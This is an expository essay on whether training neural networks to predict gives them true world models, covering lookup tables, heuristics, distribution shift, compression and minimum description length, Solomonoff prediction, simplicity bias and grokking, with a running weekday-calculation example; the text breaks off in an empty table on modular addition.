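# Does accurate prediction produce a true model of the world? Lookup tables, heuristics and distribution shift

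## Lookup tables, heuristics and world models: the terms of the question

A machine-learning system can predict accurately because it has learned the process that produces its data, because it has stored the answers, or because it has collected rules of thumb that happen to work on the kind of examples it was trained on. A *world model* is a set of internal states, and rules for updating them, that match those of the process behind the data in whole or in part. Researchers have long disagreed about whether training a system to predict tends to give it a world model.

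Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that the world is its own best model. Large language models revived the debate, and Melanie Mitchell describes both sides in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a large network trained to predict the next word learns a compressed representation of the world that produced the text. Critics such as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store.

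### How a predictor learns, and how researchers score it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it examples, compares each output with what actually happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. These examples are the training set. Researchers keep other examples from the same source out of training and score the finished network on them. This is called the held-out test, and it is needed because a network that scores well on the training set might have only memorized it.

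When a predictor outputs probabilities, the usual score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A predictor of weekdays that spreads its probability evenly over the seven days has a loss of log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits, on every date. If it puts 99 per cent on the right day, its loss is about 0.015 bits. If it puts 99 per cent on a wrong day and divides the rest evenly among the other six, its loss is more than 9 bits. In the long run, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

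Language models are scored the same way on sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a game, moves. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block mixes information from earlier positions into each list and then transforms the result. The output layer then computes the probabilities for the next token from the list at the last position.

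As a small example, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a transformer of about 25 million parameters on 18 million games of the board game Othello, each given only as a list of moves, and kept 2 million more for validation. A program had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so they knew exactly what the best prediction was, namely equal probability for each legal move. With ten legal moves, the loss for that prediction is 3.3 bits, and knowing Othello strategy cannot lower it.

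A held-out test detects a predictor that has only memorised its examples, but it is nearly useless for detecting one that relies on a regularity specific to the data source, because the held-out examples share that regularity. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler. Malignant lesions in that dataset more often had a ruler beside them, so testing the network on more photographs from the same collection would not have revealed the problem. Another system played the video game Breakout skilfully, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels.

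*In-distribution* performance is performance on data drawn by the same random process as the training data, whether or not the particular examples are new. A *distribution shift* is a change in that process between training and use, and *out-of-distribution* generalisation means staying accurate after such a change.

### Three ways to name a weekday

Suppose the task is to name the weekday of any date from 1 January 1901 to 31 December 2099. The period has 199 years, 49 of them leap years, for a total of 72,684 days.

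A lookup table stores an answer for each date without computing anything from the date's structure. With all 72,684 entries, it is correct for every date in the period but has no answer for 1 January 2100.

A shorter method uses the fact that 365 days are 52 weeks and one day, so a given date moves forward one weekday each year, plus one more for each leap day in between. The first of January 1901 was a Tuesday. The first of January 2099 comes 198 years and 49 leap days later. That makes 247 steps, or 35 weeks and two days, so it falls on a Thursday. The only difficulty is counting leap days, and the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" gives the right count throughout this period.

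The Gregorian calendar has an exception to the four-year rule. As the U.S. Naval Observatory explains in *Leap Years*, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be. The four-year rule still gives the correct weekday for 28 February 2100, a Sunday, but then adds a Monday, 29 February, that is not in the calendar. Its weekdays are therefore one day off from 1 March 2100, and two days off after it adds another false leap day in 2200. The full Gregorian rule stays correct. Iversen (2025), in *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation to Determine the Gregorian Day*, builds an algorithm that follows the full rule. It counts the days since Friday 15 October 1582, when the calendar came into use, and takes the remainder after dividing by seven.

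The four-year rule is a *heuristic*, a rule that gives the right answer on some range of inputs without following the process that produces the answer. Relying on the ruler in the skin photographs was a *shortcut*, a heuristic that uses a feature correlated with the answer in the training data but not tied to it elsewhere. The four-year rule is incomplete, but it isn't a shortcut, because divisibility by four is part of how the calendar works.

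Now hold back a tenth of the dates at random and test on them. A table of the remaining nine-tenths fails at once. But the four-year rule and the Gregorian rule get the same score, to the last decimal place, and they would do so on any test from within the period, however large. The data cannot decide between them. Which one a learner ends up with depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of function it tends to choose when the data allow several. (One might hope that a preference for short descriptions would settle the matter, but here the wrong rule is the shorter one.)

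The four-year rule is also a reasonable heuristic to build into a device. Analog Devices' *DS3231*, a clock chip for servers, power meters and other products, keeps the date and weekday with leap-year correction "Valid Up to 2100". The manufacturer does not state on its product page which rule the chip uses, but the limit matches the year in which the four-year rule next fails.

In 1989 the psychologist Dennis Norris tried to train a network to imitate savants who can name the weekday of any date. According to Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, his plain network learned its training dates but failed on new ones, as a lookup table would. Norris concluded that a network needs a human to break the task into steps. Weijters and colleagues disputed this. They trained single networks on a fifth of the dates from 1950 to 1999 and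 tested them on others from the same years. With plain training, the networks got 28.8 per cent of the new dates wrong, compared with the 86 per cent expected from guessing. Adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps the connection strengths small, cut the errors sharply. A method that also pushed the network's internal activity into clusters cut them further.

So a different training method on the same task moved the result away from memorisation. It is much less clear what the better networks had learned. All the test dates came from the same fifty years, in which the four-year rule and the Gregorian rule agree. Each year had its own input unit, so the network could not be tested on dates in 2100. Weijters and colleagues also looked for a readable intermediate step in their best date network and did not find one.

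### What can change between training and use

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the outcome's dependence on the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. A vision model trained on daytime images encounters covariate shift when it has to work at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). It helps here to divide covariate shift into new inputs and new combinations of familiar parts, because they cause different predictors to fail.

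The year 2100 is a new input. A January or February date in a leap year is a new combination if the training dates include every month and every year, but no January or February from a leap year. A learner could then adopt the rule "in a leap year, move every date on by one weekday". That fits all the training data, because the extra day has already occurred by March. It fails on every date in January and February of a leap year, when the leap day has not yet passed. This error is plausible. Norris eventually got over 90 per cent of new dates right by training three separate networks on three subtasks, and almost all the remaining mistakes fell in those two months of leap years. The Gregorian rule gets these dates right because it counts the days that have actually passed.

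A rule for calculating weekdays can fail, however, when the mechanism changes, in this case the calendar. In 1752, Parliament moved Britain from the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year without exception, to the Gregorian one. It dropped eleven dates to do so, and Wednesday 2 September was followed by Thursday 14 September. The Gregorian rule gives Saturday for 2 September 1752, but in Britain that day was a Wednesday.

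| Date | Table for 1901–2099 | Four-year rule | Gregorian rule | Weekday in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2099 | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday |
| 28 February 2100 | no answer | Sunday | Sunday | Sunday |
| 1 March 2100 | no answer | Tuesday | Monday | Monday |
| 2 September 1752, London | no answer | Thursday | Saturday | Wednesday |

A perfect model of the Gregorian calendar contains no information about when Britain adopted it, so someone has to supply that date or the predictor has to learn again from new examples. The model is easier to correct than a table, because only the leap-year rule and the starting point have to change, while a table needs a new answer for every date. The seven-day cycle stays the same. More data from the original calendar will not help and may make predictions worse. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) derives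 a formula for prediction error in an idealised setting and finds that, when the mechanism has changed enough, error can rise as the training set grows.

The line between new inputs and a changed mechanism is less firm than the definitions suggest. The calendar's mechanism changes in 2100 if we describe it by the four-year rule, but only the year changes if we describe it by the Gregorian rule. Data up to 2099 can't settle whether the mechanism changes, because they contain no outcome for 2100 to compare with the real one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails for this reason when the inputs in use lie outside the range seen in training.

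### How much a world model has to do

The weakest useful sense of "world model" requires only that a system keep track of the current state of things. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this sense precise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a network that controls its motors. The room is the world, and the robot's position on a floor plan is a simplified picture of it. The network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, recovers that position from the network's internal activations. Researchers look for such a function by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from the activations.

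This definition is too broad on its own, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the camera image, and as *emergent* only if none could read it from the motor commands. It is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, setting an activation to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. For instance, in a network trained on Amazon reviews, one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and fixing it at zero or one made the generated text negative or positive respectively. Li and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of these conditions, because a table of move sequences can predict every position in noughts and crosses and they see no use in calling such a table a model of the game.

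A stronger sense adds dynamics, the way one state leads to the next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S is the state and A is any action taken. The clock chip has a simple state, the date and weekday it holds, and simple dynamics, since it advances both at midnight.

The strongest sense of "world model" includes the effects of interventions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, want a model from which an agent can infer what is the case, imagine what could come next and evaluate what its own interference would do. The calendar reform shows how this differs from mere dynamics. The day after Wednesday 2 September was numbered the 14th. Somebody who knew only how weekdays go with dates would count twelve days forward and expect a Monday. It was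 a Thursday, because weekdays follow the actual sequence of days and not the numbers that Parliament gives them. Getting this right takes a *causal model*, which specifies what each variable depends on and therefore what happens when somebody changes one from outside.

Mitchell reports that Jacob Andreas of MIT gives a similar ordering, with the solar system as the example. The simplest model is a lookup table of fixed questions and answers. Next is a map, which shows where the planets are, and then an orrery, a clockwork model that also shows how they move. The last is a gravitational simulator, which can also be used to work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Evidence that a network has one kind of model does not show that it has a kind further up the ordering. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Othello and on a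 small world of moving discs, and could decode the state of the world well from every network. But when they used the same probes to change that state, the predictions changed as they should in only some of the networks.

### Mixtures

Table, heuristic and model are points on a scale, and most real predictors sit somewhere between them. The Gregorian calendar repeats exactly every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is 20,871 whole weeks. A program could store the weekdays for those 146,097 days, divide any year by 400, and use the remainder to look up the answer. The program is nearly all table, but one line of arithmetic keeps it correct for as long as the calendar lasts. A 28-year table with a similar line works from 1901 to 2099, then fails on 1 March 2100, as does the four-year rule.

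Where a predictor sits on the scale also depends on the question. The Gregorian rule is the actual process that assigns weekdays to dates, but it is an approximation when used to keep the calendar in step with the seasons. Its average year is 365.2425 days, while the Naval Observatory gives about 365.2422 days for the cycle of the seasons.

Trained networks show the same mixture. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents evidence that a Llama language model solves weekday problems with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary base-10 addition. When the researchers copied internal activations from weekday problems into addition problems, the answers were consistently four higher than the sums, so a sum of 6 came out as 10. This suggests that the model adds by a general procedure but links each day's name to a number through something closer to a short table with unusual numbering.

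Li and colleagues suspect that many networks combine a world model with heuristics. They also speculate that in a general-purpose system we can hope to find at most a *local* world model, which controls the output on some subjects but has no effect on others.

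## Why compression is expected to favour true models, and what the argument needs

The main reason to expect training on prediction alone to produce a world model is an argument about compression. Data from a simple process have a short description, which consists of the process itself and any random noise. A learner under pressure to describe its data briefly should therefore learn the process, because a list of answers takes far more space, and a large collection of rules of thumb probably does too.

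In Ilya Sutskever's best-known example, a language model reads a murder mystery up to the point where the text reveals the criminal. If the model can predict the name, he said in 2019, "then it must have figured out" from the evidence who did it (quoted in Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argued on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence. Melanie Mitchell and other sceptics say a network may instead have acquired a "bag of heuristics" that don't fit together into a model. Both sides accept that the networks predict well, but they disagree about what good prediction requires. Part of that question can be treated with exact mathematics.

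### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a predictor that gives every day a 3/4 probability of being dry and a 1/4 probability of being wet, and the sender wants to transmit a weather record. *Arithmetic coding*, a method from the 1970s, turns the record into a single number between 0 and 1. The sender starts with the whole interval and assigns the lower three-quarters to "dry" and the upper quarter to "wet". If the first day is dry, the interval shrinks to the part from 0 to 0.75, which the sender divides in the same proportions. If the second day is wet, the interval shrinks to the part from 0.5625 to 0.75. Its width, 3/16, is the probability of the record so far. The binary fraction 0.101 (0.625 in decimal) lies inside this interval, so the sender transmits 101. The receiver makes the same divisions and finds that 0.625 is below 0.75,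 so the first day was dry, and above 0.5625, so the second was wet.

Likely records leave a wide interval, which a few binary digits can pick out, while unlikely ones leave a narrow interval that takes more digits. An interval of width p takes about −log₂ p bits. The width is the product of the predicted probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

code length ≈ Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives a formula for the length of a file compressed with a language model, in which each term is the log loss on one token. The compressed file is therefore as long as the total loss, to within a bit or two, so reducing the loss shortens the file. The conversion also works in reverse. If adding a symbol makes a compressor's output b bits longer, one can give that symbol a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, which turns a file compressor such as gzip into a predictor.

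The equivalence between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured how well large models compress data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. The researchers argue for studying prediction through compression because, in their words, "a model that compresses well generalizes well".

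The results from their own smaller networks complicate that slogan. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0 per cent of its original size, but it expanded photographs to 215.8 per cent of theirs. A network with 200,000 parameters did worse on Wikipedia, at 30.9 per cent, and better on photographs, at 194.0 per cent. A network can therefore compress one source well and another very badly.

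### Counting the predictor as well as the data

The argument so far has assumed that the receiver already has the predictor, but a full description of the data must include the predictor as well as the compressed data. A low loss shortens only the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip. But at two bytes per parameter, the network itself takes up about 14 gigabytes, and including it raised the total to 1,408.9 per cent.

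The *minimum description length* principle counts both halves. Finzi and colleagues give its usual form, which they trace to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen:

L(x) = min [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

Here x is the data, H is a candidate predictor, L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H, and the last term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using H. The principle is to choose the predictor with the smallest total. A more complicated predictor is worth choosing only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to L(H).

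In the weekday example, the table of all 72,684 dates needs log₂ 7 bits per entry, or about 204,000 bits. The four-year rule and the Gregorian rule each need perhaps a few hundred bits, and since both give every weekday correctly, nothing else needs encoding. The table is therefore several hundred times longer than either rule, so a preference for compression excludes it. The 28-year table with its line of arithmetic is also excluded, since its 10,227 weekdays take about 28,700 bits. The argument works best against stored answers like these, because when data follow a short rule, storing a sizeable record takes far more bits than stating the rule.

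The argument can still apply to networks that are larger than their data, as real networks often are, because a description of the data doesn't have to include the parameters, such as Llama's 14 gigabytes. In *prequential coding*, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first item using the network's prediction, both sides train on that item, the sender encodes the second item using the updated network, and so on. The sender doesn't have to transmit the parameters, because the receiver ends up with the same ones. The total length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of the training program, which is small. By this measure, a huge network that learns quickly gives a short description of its data.

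Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much of the description belongs to the network. They add up the gaps between the loss at each training step and the final loss. The sum is zero if training brings no improvement, as with random data, small if the network learns an easy pattern at once, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. They warn that this estimate, which comes from prequential coding, is rough, and they check it against a more rigorous method that takes two to ten times as long. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets alike.

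### When an extra clause is worth its bits

Compression eliminates the lookup table but leaves two rules, and the shorter one is wrong. In a programming language such as Python, the shorter rule counts leap days as y//4, the year divided by four and rounded down. The full Gregorian rule adds −y//100+y//400, which is 14 more characters, or 112 bits at eight bits a character. For every year from 1900 to 2099, these two terms add up to −15, so a program for that period can replace them by adjusting its starting point. Including them would add 112 bits to the program without saving any bits elsewhere.

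More generally, let A be a short predictor and B the same predictor with an extra clause of c bits. The longer one gives the shorter total description only if

Σ log₂ [ p_B(xᵢ) / p_A(xᵢ) ] > c

where the sum runs over the data in the record. If the clause matters for only k exceptional cases, and saves s bits on each, the condition is simply k × s > c. With no exceptions in the record, the left side is zero. More data of the same kind, even a thousand times more, will not change that.

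For events that are rare but do occur, the condition is less severe than one might expect. Suppose an event happens on a fraction ε of occasions. Without the clause, the best a predictor can do is give the event a probability of ε every time. Its loss then comes to about log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 bits per occurrence, including the small cost of hedging on all the occasions when nothing happens. A clause that says exactly when the event will occur saves all of this, so in a record of N observations it is worth including if

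N × ε × [ log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 ] > c

For an event that happens once in a thousand observations, a 112-bit clause that predicts it exactly saves as many bits as it adds after about 9,800 observations, or ten occurrences. For an event that happens once in a million, this takes about 5.2 million observations, but these contain only five or six occurrences. Fewer are needed because each occurrence of a rarer event takes more bits to encode without the clause. A clause that predicts the event only roughly needs more occurrences. A large training set can therefore justify rules about quite unusual events, but compression always leaves out rules for events that never occur in it.

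Even after an exception appears, patching the false rule can take fewer bits than adding the true clause. If the weekday record continues beyond 2099, the four-year rule is wrong every day from 1 March 2100. If each wrong date has to be listed with its proper weekday, at roughly 20 bits an entry, the Gregorian clause becomes shorter than the list on the sixth wrong date, 6 March 2100. A more flexible language allows a single patch that moves every date from 1 March 2100 onwards back by one weekday. This corrects the whole of the following century, and a similar patch does the same in 2200. If each of these patches also takes 20 bits, the Gregorian clause becomes shorter only at the sixth patch, which is due in 2700 because 2400 is a leap year under both rules. These bit counts are rough, but in both cases the true rule gives the shorter description only once the false rule needs a sixth correction.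 Whether that takes a week or six centuries depends on which corrections the language can express in few bits.

### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, seems at first to rule out this kind of mistake. Instead of choosing one program, Solomonoff's predictor averages over all of them. Delétang and colleagues write it as

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

where q stands for each predictor that one can write in a chosen programming language, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and q(x) is the probability it gives to the data. Every additional bit of length halves a predictor's weight.

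A strong guarantee follows almost at once. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x) for every q. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of the process that produced the data by at most the length of a program for that process, however long the record. Suppose the process is deterministic and has a program of 300 bits. Its own log loss is zero, so the predictor's total loss is at most 300 bits. Each time the predictor gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 300 times, even in an endless sequence.

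For processes that involve chance, Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared difference between predicted and true probabilities is finite, so the errors must approach zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the upper limit on this total as the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress that the theorem assumes only that the data come from some probability distribution that a computer could calculate.

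The expectation in this theorem is over sequences that the true process generates, and the predictions converge to the truth with probability 1 under that same process. The theorem limits how many mistakes occur, but not when they occur.

Suppose the four-year rule takes 300 bits and the Gregorian rule 412, and the sum includes only these two rules. Until 28 February 2100, both predict every day correctly, so their relative weights do not change, and the odds remain 2¹¹² to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. The next day, the mixture gives the actual weekday a probability of about 2⁻¹¹² and loses 112 bits. Two centuries of correct predictions did not make this error any less likely. The mixture predicts correctly from then on, and its total loss is 412 bits, the most the theorem allows.

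The theorem also covers a change of mechanism, as long as the predictor keeps learning. A process that follows the Julian calendar until September 1752 and the Gregorian one afterwards can be described by a single program, which is longer because it must include the date of the change and the new rule. The predictor incurs those extra bits as prediction loss when the change comes, and then recovers. But the usual test of out-of-distribution generalisation fixes a network's parameters at the end of training and scores it on its first encounter with the new conditions, when most of that loss is still to come.

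### Short in which language, and in how much time

Whether the Gregorian rule is longer than the four-year rule depends on the programming language. Python's standard date library includes the whole Gregorian calendar, so a programmer who may use it can call the true rule in fewer characters than she needs to write out the four-year rule. As Finzi and colleagues note, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. One can ignore that constant in theorems about infinite sequences, but it matters here because only 112 bits separate the two rules and no amount of data from before 2100 will widen the gap. In a neural network, the nearest thing to a language is the architecture together with the training method, and what is easy to express there may be very different from what is easy to express in Python.

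Time is a more basic limitation. A program's length does not indicate how long it takes to run, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises program length plus expected log loss. They call the length of that program the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what the same observer has to treat as noise.

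A pseudorandom number generator shows how much the limit matters. It is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. With unlimited time, one could try every key and predict the string. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can predict it noticeably better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The string therefore has a short true description that a practical learner cannot find by trying to compress it.

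Finzi and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes when they trained language-model networks to predict cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, all equally short to state. The networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns called gliders, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued.

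A further experiment with rule 54 is the most direct evidence here on the dispute over heuristics. One network predicted the final state in a single leap. Another could write out the intermediate states, and so apply the rule step by step. With little computing power, the single-leap network gave the shorter total description, and the network itself took up a growing share of that description as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning more about gliders and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly gave a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the rule itself. If this reading is right, the best predictor for the available computing power was at first a growing collection of heuristics, which took longer to describe than the true rule, and later the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues regard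 the sudden drop as unusual, and expect that with natural data more computing power will normally reveal more structure instead of a simple underlying rule.

They also built a small counterpart to Sutskever's detective story, in which the reader has to infer who the murderer is, though the novelist may have chosen the murderer before writing a word. Their program generates a sequence from a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, then shows the network the sequence and only part of the table. To predict well, the network must use the part it can see and estimate the rest from the sequence. The trained networks reached the theoretical loss for doing both. Sutskever's claim holds in this case, since good prediction required working out something hidden. But the process that generated the data did not include the method for working it out, and that method takes a longer program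 than the process does.

A network with lower loss also hasn't always learned more useful structure. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final board or the final board followed by the moves. It is easy to work out the board from the moves but hard to recover the moves from the board. The board-first networks had higher loss and higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the others on chess puzzles and were significantly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a new task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

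### Whether training favours simple functions

Ordinary training reduces loss but does not measure how many bits it takes to describe the network. For the compression argument to apply, a preference for simplicity has to come from somewhere else. It might come from the network itself. Many parameter settings produce the same function, and simple functions might correspond to far more settings than complicated ones.

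Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) reported in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that when a network's parameters are set at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as the weights in Solomonoff's sum do. They could not vary this bias towards simple functions, so they could not show that it was why trained networks succeed on new examples.

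In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of neural networks' bias towards simple functions. They used networks with a certain activation function, in which widening the range of the random starting parameters weakens the bias. They studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Such a function can be written as a string of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, and they measured its complexity by how well a standard method compresses that string. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker bias on 64 of the combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

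About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The networks with the strong bias did well on simple target functions, while those with the weaker bias did much worse. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also varied the range of starting parameters in networks for recognising digits and small photographs, and a wider range again led to more errors on new images.

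Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. It still failed because the number of functions doubles with every additional bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function halves at the same rate, the complex functions are together more probable than the simple ones. Ordinary networks come close to this balance, which is why Mingard and colleagues describe them as having an inbuilt Occam's razor.

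This is good evidence that networks have something like the preference the compression argument needs. Networks with the strong bias also made the calendar mistake, in that the function training produced most often was usually simpler than the target. The test inputs came from the same set of 128 inputs as the training inputs, so the result concerns in-distribution success.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of the same preference when several features of the data can each be used to predict the correct answer. In one of their datasets, each picture showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The digit is the easier clue, but the vehicle is nearly as reliable, and a network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4 per cent of them correctly. They then tested networks trained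 on the combined pictures, shuffling either the digits or the vehicles among the test examples. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. Four standard image networks all behaved this way.

In artificial data, a feature's simplicity was defined exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes. The networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 more complicated ones were just as predictive. They also did so in a dataset where the simple feature allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and each complicated feature alone allowed 100 per cent. Without the simple feature, networks learned to use the others and made no errors on new examples, but when it was present they reached only 94 to 95 per cent accuracy.

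Relying on the simple feature in that dataset does not give the minimum description length. The feature carries no information about the class of one example in ten, so a model that relies on it needs a full extra bit for each of those examples, or about 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. A complicated feature takes a fixed number of bits to describe and removes the need for all of these extra bits, so with enough examples the shortest description must include it. The networks classified between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of their *training* examples correctly, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, which amounts to a simple heuristic plus a lookup table. Training therefore seems to have a bias towards simplicity that differs from a preference for the shortest total description, and in this case the bias gave a worse result than that preference would have.

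It is hard to say how often real data contain such a trap. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that the trap should be common in the problems that matter most. Vision took evolution millions of years and engineers decades of work, so an easy solution is suspect: "Simple solutions to complex problems are likely to rely on superficial features." The proposed remedy begins with training a deliberately small network on the same data. If that network does well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This reverses Occam's razor for hard problems, but it would be bad advice for working out the day of the week from a date, where a small program can capture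 the true rule completely. Telling the two kinds of problem apart requires some idea of how complicated the true process is, which the training loss does not provide.

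## Modular addition: a network that moves from a table to a rule

Modular addition has a short, fully known rule, and researchers have watched networks learn that rule after first storing answers. Adding two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means taking their ordinary sum and subtracting 113 if it is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Moving a weekday forward is the same operation modulo 7. The full addition table covers 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 follows 7.

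### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. After 100,000 steps it was still barely better than guessing on the other half, so it looked like a lookup table. By about a million steps it was almost perfect on that half too. The researchers called this late success *grokking*.

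The delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. For one operation, when the training share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. For some operations, the network only memorised its training examples. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it found no pattern within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. That formula is only a few characters longer than x + y, so a transformer can fail to learn a rule even when its formula is short.

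### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113, about 3,830 pairs. They then used its weights to work out what method it had learned after grokking.

The network represents each number as an angle. The 113 numbers are spaced evenly round a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding 113 leaves a number unchanged modulo 113. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order, and with k = 14, each number is 14 places on from the one before.

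The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo 113.

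The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. Seven numbers on a circle are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.223 (after rounding), and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

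| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
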